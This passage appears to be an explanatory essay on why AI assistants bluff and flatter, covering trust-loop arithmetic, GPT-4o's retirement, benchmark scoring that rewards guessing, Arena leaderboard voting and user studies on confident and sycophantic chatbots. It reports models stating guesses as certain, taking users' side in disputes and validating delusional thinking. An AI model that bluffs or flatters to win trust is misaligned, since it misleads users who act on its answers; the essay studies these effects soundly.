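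Users who return to a chatbot often are not necessarily better off for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

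### When bluffing stops paying

How much would users have to check a model's answers for honesty to be the better policy? Suppose the model has only a guess to offer. It can hedge, or it can bluff by stating the guess as if it were certain. In this invented example, users' trust on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.64 after a confident answer, 0.40 after a hedged one and 0 after a confident answer that they find to be wrong. Half of the bluffs are right.

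If users check a share c of all answers, they catch c/2 of the bluffs, because only half are wrong. Average trust after a bluff is then 0.64 × (1 − c/2), compared with 0.40 after hedging. Bluffing therefore produces more trust than hedging as long as users check fewer than 75% of answers.

More generally, bluffing stops paying when the share of answers checked reaches

c = (S − H) / (w × (S − F)),

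where S is trust after a sure answer, H is trust after a hedged one, F is trust after an exposed bluff, and w is the share of bluffs that are wrong.

The result depends heavily on w. In the houseplant example, the confident diagnosis was wrong in only 30 cases out of 100. The formula then gives 1.25, meaning users would have to check 125% of answers, which is impossible. Even if users checked every answer, average trust after the confident answer would be 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.45, which is still more than hedging earns. With these trust values, checking can deter bluffs only if they are wrong more than 37.5% of the time. This is consistent with Sah and colleagues' suggestion that mild overconfidence may go unpunished.

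Less checking is needed to deter bluffing when exposed errors do the developer more harm. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, confident errors also reduced trust in later answers. If the developer counts an exposed bluff as −0.64 rather than 0 to include this loss of trust, bluffing stops benefiting it once users check 37.5% of answers, or 62.5% in the houseplant case. A customer who cancels a large contract over one serious mistake would lower these thresholds further.

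Easier checking doesn't change the threshold, but it makes users more likely to reach it. Suppose a user thinks 10% of confident answers are wrong and that acting on a wrong one would waste an hour of her time. Checking saves her six minutes on average, so she will run a two-minute software test every time but won't spend twenty minutes reading medical papers. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, checking saves an hour on average and the reading becomes worthwhile. But the more she trusts confident answers, the less reason she has to check them. If a model earns her trust on easy questions, she is therefore less likely to catch its confident guesses on hard ones.

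If half of each adviser's advice is right, participants' ratings in the table above give the confident adviser an average of 3.40 and the cautious one about 3.63 when people always learn the truth. When people never learn it, the averages are 3.54 and 3.20. The two advisers would be rated equally if people learned the truth about 60% of the time. This estimate is rough because each adviser in the study was always right or always wrong. Still, participants paid to check a confident adviser 13% of the time, far below 60%.

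Users learn of some mistakes without deliberately checking, because events reveal them. When events rarely reveal mistakes, as with advice about a quarrel, users may stay below the break-even point indefinitely.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The argument from autonomy would hold even if users could check everything an assistant told them. People choose doctors and teachers partly for their manner, and few people think there is one correct amount of warmth. A developer that makes its assistant less warm than users want imposes its own taste on them.

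In 2020, OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees at the time thought this use too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

The question came up again on a much larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 validated users less than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it colder and felt as if they had lost a friend.

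OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o at the same time. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to watch how many people used the old model before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style.

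The company then tried to offer that style without the old model. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to growth targets. OpenAI took the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

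On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company cited low usage, with only 0.1% of users choosing the model on any given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Users of the model protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, and some began building their own versions through OpenAI's service for software developers, where the model was still available. This time the company went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

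The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only paying customers could use it by then, and they had to select it instead of the default. But most people who could have chosen it evidently didn't, so the protests were a poor guide to what users in general wanted. The episode supports the autonomy argument in one respect, since it shows that people want different things and no single default will suit them all.

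### Liking an answer and wanting that kind of assistant

One objection is that preference data record what pleased users at the time, which may not be what they would choose after thinking about it. A user may enjoy reading that her business plan is brilliant and yet, if asked, say she wants an assistant that would tell her if it weren't. A developer who relies on her clicks would then build an assistant that praises her plan even when it is flawed.

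OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 looks like an example. People in the company's tests preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. After the release, users complained loudly about the flattery, and by the second day OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. But those who complained were not necessarily those who had liked it in the tests, so the episode may show only that users disagreed with one another.

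Defenders of users' choices can reply that a considered preference is still the user's own. If clicks are a poor record of that preference, they can argue, developers should ask people what kind of assistant they want and let them choose it in advance, rather than decide for them. GPT-4o's supporters also had more to go on than momentary pleasure, since many had used the model for months, compared it with its successor and could explain what they would miss. Some may have benefited from it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts.

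Long use doesn't guarantee a considered choice, though. Johnson also thought that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend, and it is hard to judge a companion impartially while dreading its loss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The argument that competent adults may choose for themselves is weak when the user is losing touch with reality or is a child. Denying everyone else a friendly assistant would need much more justification.

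The case for relying on users' choices is strongest for tone. A user who selects "friendly" has chosen a tone and can change it if she tires of it. But she hasn't agreed to be told that a wrong answer is right, and she can't consent to that if she doesn't know it is happening. She may not notice, since most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* couldn't tell which of their chatbots was more sycophantic.

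Settings could also weaken the trust loop, because a person who wants more warmth can choose it without changing the default for everyone. This works only if the developer accounts for the setting when it learns from her reactions. If it pools her thumbs-up for a friendly answer with everyone else's, her rating can still make the next model friendlier for people who would have chosen "candid".

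## The view that faulty rankings and benchmarks are to blame

Developers judge their models by test scores as well as by users' reactions. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. If the marking favours bluffing, a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that bluffs, even if users would prefer one that didn't. On this view, the remedy is to change the marking, which should be easier than changing people's tastes or a company's need for revenue.

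### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students sitting an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than declining to answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining.

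Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious model says "I don't know" to the other 40. The guesser answers them with a 10% chance of being right each time, and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The guesser scores 64 and the cautious model 60, even though only the guesser gave false answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". These include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

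A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur constantly in its training text, but it can often only guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model fresh from pre-training will get at least about as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. Later training can teach the model to decline these questions, but this lowers its accuracy scores.

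Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a benchmark should subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. With this penalty, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the guesser falls to 64 − 108 = −44.

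Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose that test-makers state the penalty in the question, as in a fair exam, and include it in the main benchmarks. A separate test for hallucination has little effect if dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

In an experiment reported in the published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues gave four models a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and declined to respond if its two answers disagreed. The researchers measured how this changed the results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In the version of the test that penalised wrong answers, each question stated a rule equivalent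 to gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, with safeguard | Penalised score, no safeguard | Penalised score, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the safeguard if they judged it by accuracy but adopt it if they judged it by the penalised score.

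The experiment also showed that stating a penalty for errors doesn't make a model careful. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. New scoring would therefore help only if developers trained their models to do well under it.

Accuracy alone can hide large differences in error rates, as two of OpenAI's smaller models show. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%. A cautious model can thus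 compete on accuracy if told that only accuracy counts.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which would benefit from scores that make its newer, more cautious models look better. That is a reason to scrutinise the choice of examples, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

These penalties affect whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds. "It's overwatering" and "It's probably overwatering" both count as answers, and both lose points if the plant has some other problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't handle phrases such as "I would guess", and say that adapting benchmarks to them would be desirable.

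This gap matters because models seldom mark their guesses in words. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers models gave carried no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three errors in four. Hedged answers were still wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64.0% compared with 40.2%. When a question left out something the model needed to know, such as which person it was about, and the model answered anyway, only 5.7% of answers included what was missing or what had been assumed.

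Benchmarks can also score calibration directly, as Humanity's Last Exam does, but a calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that gets every answer wrong and reports 0% confidence each time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but some users would ignore the low confidence ratings.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some current benchmarks do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about business, law, health and other fields. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

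Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. So when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

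The penalty has changed the order of the leading models before. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third on the penalised score, with 20 against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy and GPT-6 Astra led on the penalised score, but only by 44 to 43. Now the same model leads on both. The benchmark's questions have since changed, so the scores aren't comparable, but the two rankings differ less at the top than they did.

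Another test, Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis uses for legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalises a model for adding an invented precedent to an otherwise good brief. But it doesn't penalise bluffing by a model that can't write a good brief, because that model would have scored zero anyway.

Kalai and colleagues want the scores that people look at first to penalise wrong answers, but those scores have changed only modestly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on it makes up 5%. A further 10% comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts only right answers. Some of the other benchmarks penalise other kinds of mistakes.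 One, for example, gives no credit for an office task if the model breaks a rule while doing it.

The index also shows that a fix to a benchmark can penalise improvement. Suppose a model answers 79 questions out of 100 correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. If it learns to answer one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12 out of 20, or 60%. With the index's weights, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination, so its score falls even though it gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The effect is tiny, and the net score avoids it, but it suggests that designing a good penalty takes care.

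### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena has no answer key, only users' votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, to give each model the score that best accounts for all its wins and losses. Arena's scale is the one used for chess ratings, on which 400 points means ten-to-one odds. A model that is D points ahead should win a share of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the votes.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one has a manner that wins it 55% of the votes. Its rating would be about 35 points higher (400 × log₁₀(55/45)). If its manner won 60% of the votes, the lead would be about 70 points. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes, but if voters prefer a certain manner, more votes would measure that preference more precisely without removing the lead.

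LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group, which then ran the leaderboard, tried to separate style from substance. It added the length of answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the score calculation. The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and removes that effect from each model's score.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. One unit of extra length, on the scale LMSYS used, was worth about 43 points. After LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader stayed the same. LMSYS warned that longer answers may also be better, in which case the correction removes credit that a model deserves.

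Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would be worth about 100 points if tone were the only difference. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked to be insulted.

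None of these features measures how confident an answer sounds. A firm answer and a hedged one can have the same formatting and neutral tone, so any votes an answer gains by sounding sure still count towards the model's score. The correction for length could make this worse, because hedging takes words. In the houseplant example, the hedged answer was more than twice as long as the confident one. If voters like long answers, the hedged answer gains some votes for its length. The correction removes that benefit but leaves the confident answer's benefit from sounding sure.

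Arena could have a language model rate how confident each answer sounds and correct for that too. But confidence, unlike emoji, is sometimes part of a good answer. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level should get a firm reply. A general correction would penalise justified confidence as much as bluffing. To tell them apart, Arena would have to know which answers were right, and it was designed to rank models without that knowledge.

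Arena's faults are harder to blame on scoring than a benchmark's are. The makers of a benchmark know the right answers and can decide how heavily to penalise wrong ones. Arena measures what voters like, so if voters like confident errors, an accurate ranking of their preferences will favour the models that make them.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Developers can also tailor models to Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a second-place leaderboard score that belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard,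 where it later came 32nd.

The two versions may have differed in more than manner, so the gap between 2nd and 32nd place doesn't measure the effect of manner alone. But the experimental version dropped in the ranking when Arena corrected for style, tone and emoji, so manner was part of its appeal. The people who downloaded Llama 4 got the version that voters liked less, so in this case the leaderboard distorted Meta's advertising more than its product.

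*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's own practices gave some companies an advantage. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. OpenAI had also tested GPT-4o there anonymously. A company that tests many variants can publish only the best score. The researchers also found that companies with closed models received more of Arena's data than open-source developers did, which helped them fit their models to its voters. Arena had also retired many models without telling their developers.

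Arena replied that private testing makes little difference. It estimated that a company that tested 50 variants and kept the best would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in after the release.

That estimate concerns the effect of luck. If 50 variants are equally good, one will still score highest by chance, and its score will be too high. The size of the error depends on how many votes each variant gets. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena now requires, a model's score typically varies by about 11 points in either direction. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 25. New votes would correct this error, as Arena says.

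Variants can also differ in ways that voters notice. If one of the 27 is chattier or sounds more certain, and voters like that, it will keep its lead as new votes come in after the release. Arena's reply therefore answers the charge that companies can get a high score by luck, but not the charge that they can use private tests to find the style voters like best. Whether that is a fault depends on the style, since a company might also find that voters prefer clear explanations.

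Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address some of the criticisms. The leaderboard now lists only publicly available models. If a model joins the leaderboard before its general release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. A score based on private tests counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

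However, companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw the ones that do badly. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. A company that sees which of its answers won can use them to train a model that wins more often, whether by being right more often or by pleasing voters in some other way.

### Whether the voters are any good

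Other critics object to the votes themselves. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has a commercial reason to criticise a service that relies on volunteers.

Taken literally, the figure would make the votes about as reliable as coin tosses, which would disagree with any judge's choice between two answers about half the time. But Arena voters can also declare a tie, which leaves more room for disagreement, and 500 votes may not be typical of 82 million. The votes also can't be purely random, because random votes would give every model about the same score.

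A ranking can still put the better model first when most voters are careless, as long as the careless votes are random. If 30% of voters reliably pick the better answer and the other 70% choose at random, the better model wins 65% of the votes. But if the 70% pick whichever answer sounds more confident, and the worse model always sounds more confident, the worse model wins 70% of the votes. Surge's figure doesn't show which case Arena is closer to. To find out, someone would have to check whether the votes that Surge disagreed with tended to favour the same kind of answer.

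Arena's votes can also affect which models people use, even if developers don't respond to them. In February 2026, Arena introduced Max, which uses earlier votes to predict which model will answer each question best and sends the question there. Since May, Max has been the default for people who chat with a single model on Arena's site. If voters favour models that sound sure, people who use Max will get more of their answers from those models.

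### Whether anyone would follow better scores

Better scoring helps only if the people who choose models pay attention to it. Little public evidence shows which scores business customers or other users follow. If most of them still look at accuracy, a developer that trains its model to decline more questions will seem to have fallen behind.

But they may not have to give up the old scores. If a wrong answer loses one point, the cautious model from the earlier example still scores 60, while the guesser's score falls from 64 to 28. In an index that averages scores with and without the penalty, the cautious model ranks higher once the penalised score counts for more than a ninth of the total. A fairly small change to a well-known index could therefore reverse the ranking.

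The change would have to be much larger if the guesses were better. If 40% of the guesses are right, the guesser gets 16 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76 without the penalty and 52 with it. The penalised score would then have to make up more than two-thirds of the index. This supports Kalai and colleagues' warning that a few extra tests won't be enough, at least for models whose guesses are often right.

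However, developers don't seem to pursue accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most benchmarks continued to reward guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on the ordinary version of SimpleQA. It may have done so because customers complain about invented facts, or because its staff thought the newer model was more honest. In either case, benchmark scoring can't be the only influence on how often models guess.

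A better score wouldn't guarantee a better assistant either. If the questions in a benchmark include the penalty for an error, a model could learn to be careful only when the penalty is stated and go on guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks why a houseplant's leaves are yellow won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. Testing whether the model is careful with ordinary questions as well would also require penalising wrong answers without announcing it. But the test-maker would then have to choose the size of the penalty, and one that suits a question about a houseplant is far too low for a question about a drug dose.

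## Whether users prefer a confident answer that is wrong

Each of the three views depends on what users prefer, which may mean that they like an answer, believe it, act on it or choose the same assistant again. A user might enjoy a flattering assistant but ignore its advice, or follow the advice of one whose manner annoys her. Votes and thumbs-up clicks mostly record whether users liked an answer, and return visits record whether they chose the assistant again, but developers seldom find out whether users believed an answer or acted on it.

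Experiments on confident answers have mostly measured whether users believe an answer and act on it, while experiments on answers that agree with the user have also measured whether users like and choose them. Studies that report "trust" usually mean a rating that participants gave the assistant, which is closer to belief than to action. The evidence on confidence is therefore thinnest on what users like and choose, the reactions that reach developers most directly.

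### What confident wording does to belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. Some questions were trivia, and others were exam questions so hard that people without training in the subject do little better than chance.

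The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did, so the probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

The other 179 participants read explanations that the models wrote in three lengths and with low, medium or high confidence. They believed an answer more when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, even though the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' estimates came closer to the truth and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

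The size of the overestimate is hard to interpret because Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions that the models would be unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this set whatever the explanations said. The choice of questions can't explain the effects of length and wording, though, because the researchers varied those for the same questions. Some Arena voters may also have taken long answers to be correct ones, which would help explain why length affected votes more than any other feature of style that LMSYS measured.

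### Acting on wrong advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI system that displayed a confidence score beside each recommendation. Well-calibrated scores raised participants' accuracy by 20%, while badly calibrated ones raised it by only 2%, barely distinguishable from no effect. Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation with a high score, even when the recommendation was wrong. They also rejected correct recommendations with low scores, so underconfidence in correct answers does harm too.

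Participants in the study rated the system more useful when it showed high confidence, and also when its confidence was well calibrated. A developer who followed these ratings would have reason both to make the system show more confidence and to calibrate that confidence better. These goals conflict only when the system's answer is likely to be wrong, which is when users most need a warning. However, the study displayed confidence as scores, while most chat assistants convey it only through their wording.

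*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, facts and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much it still influenced participants.

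Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and learned which assistants to listen to. Helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for unhelpful ones. Participants without this feedback did not learn this. Assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and those that had always been right 38%. Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

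People relied heavily on the assistants from the beginning and cut back only when they saw mistakes. If real users behave the same way, the trust loop can raise their trust less than it could if they started out sceptical, but little will lower that trust when mistakes stay hidden.

The assistants persuaded people of true answers more easily than false ones only when participants had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who enjoy hard thinking resisted persuasion best, which is more encouraging than Price and Stone's finding that such people were, if anything, more drawn to an overconfident financial adviser.

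Jones and colleagues varied whether the advice was right but not how confident it sounded. Their results therefore show that people follow fluent wrong advice, but not how confidence affects this. A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong, but a conversational manner might sound confident or merely friendly.

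The studies provide good evidence that people believe and follow confident answers too readily when they can't see the mistakes. They provide much less evidence about whether people would choose the more confident assistant. The closest measure of that is the usefulness ratings collected by Fregosi and colleagues, in which participants favoured calibration as well as confidence.

### Agreement in quarrels

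Research on AI models agreeing with users has looked more closely at whether people would use a model again. In one large set of experiments, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models took the user's side, then tested how this affected 2,405 people.

Cheng and colleagues' headline figure, that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points and is easy to misread as a relative increase. On requests for personal advice, people who took a clear position endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39.1% of the time. The models' rates, listed in a table in an earlier version of the paper, range from 77.2% to 94.3% and average about 87%. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. A percentage increase cannot be calculated for another set of questions,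 taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts in which the verdict went against the asker, so the human rate was zero by construction. The models sided with the asker in 51% of cases.

These rates leave out answers that took no clear position, which on the advice questions made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 69% of people's. With those answers included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time on average and people about 12%, a gap of 13 points rather than 48.

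In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the agreeable replies compared with the disapproving ones. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

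| What participants reported | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they were in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% higher in one experiment | 8% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher in one experiment | 13% higher |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. The effects on their view of the dispute were smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

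None of this shows that people prefer agreement to honest advice, because that wasn't the comparison. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving version may often have been wrong. They didn't include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The imagined disputes are better evidence here, since the disapproving reply at least matched the Reddit verdict.

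The studies also suggest that people's ratings of advice may not show how much it influences them. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as written by either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposedly human replies more, but agreement swayed their judgement just as much under either label. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, by contrast, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and real human advisers 65%. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred AI advice, but neither kind changed what they did when they had an incentive to decide well.

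### Agreeable compared with what?

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an ordinary chatbot without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

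The same pattern appears in the experiments by Naveed and Fain, in which people liked the accuracy-first assistant least and liked the sycophantic ones no more than the uninstructed model. The uninstructed model was already quite sycophantic. On one test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic. The experiments divided 200 people who discussed policy and 198 who revised emails among four versions, with about 50 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. The finished emails didn't differ detectably in quality either, so even if the accuracy-first assistant gave better feedback, its users saw no clear benefit and weren't obviously wrong to rate it lower.

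Ratings can fall when an assistant agrees too much. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies with five levels of validation, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or mildly affirming replies, then fell as replies became sycophantic.

By contrast, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

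The results may differ because participants in Hall and Hart's experiment and in Naveed and Fain's each used only one assistant, while those in the choice experiment used all three in a row, which makes differences in warmth easier to notice. Arena's side-by-side votes may favour agreement for the same reason. Still, nearly half the participants in the choice experiment chose one of the less agreeable assistants, and a developer who offered only the most popular version would serve them badly.

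These results fit a pattern in which users much prefer mild support to criticism, but like stronger support no more than mild support, or even less. This matters for the trust loop because a developer gains a good deal by making a harsh model kinder, but little or nothing from further flattery. The results cover only agreement, and nobody has measured how users' preference changes as a model sounds more confident. Their preference could keep rising for longer if they find excessive certainty harder to recognise than excessive praise.

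### Better decisions from a sycophantic adviser

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) challenges the pessimistic account most directly. In its experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest, what to predict for the stock market and how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they then either chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

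The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. If such advice strengthens people's leanings, those inclined to share little and those inclined to share a lot should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the chats would have this effect.

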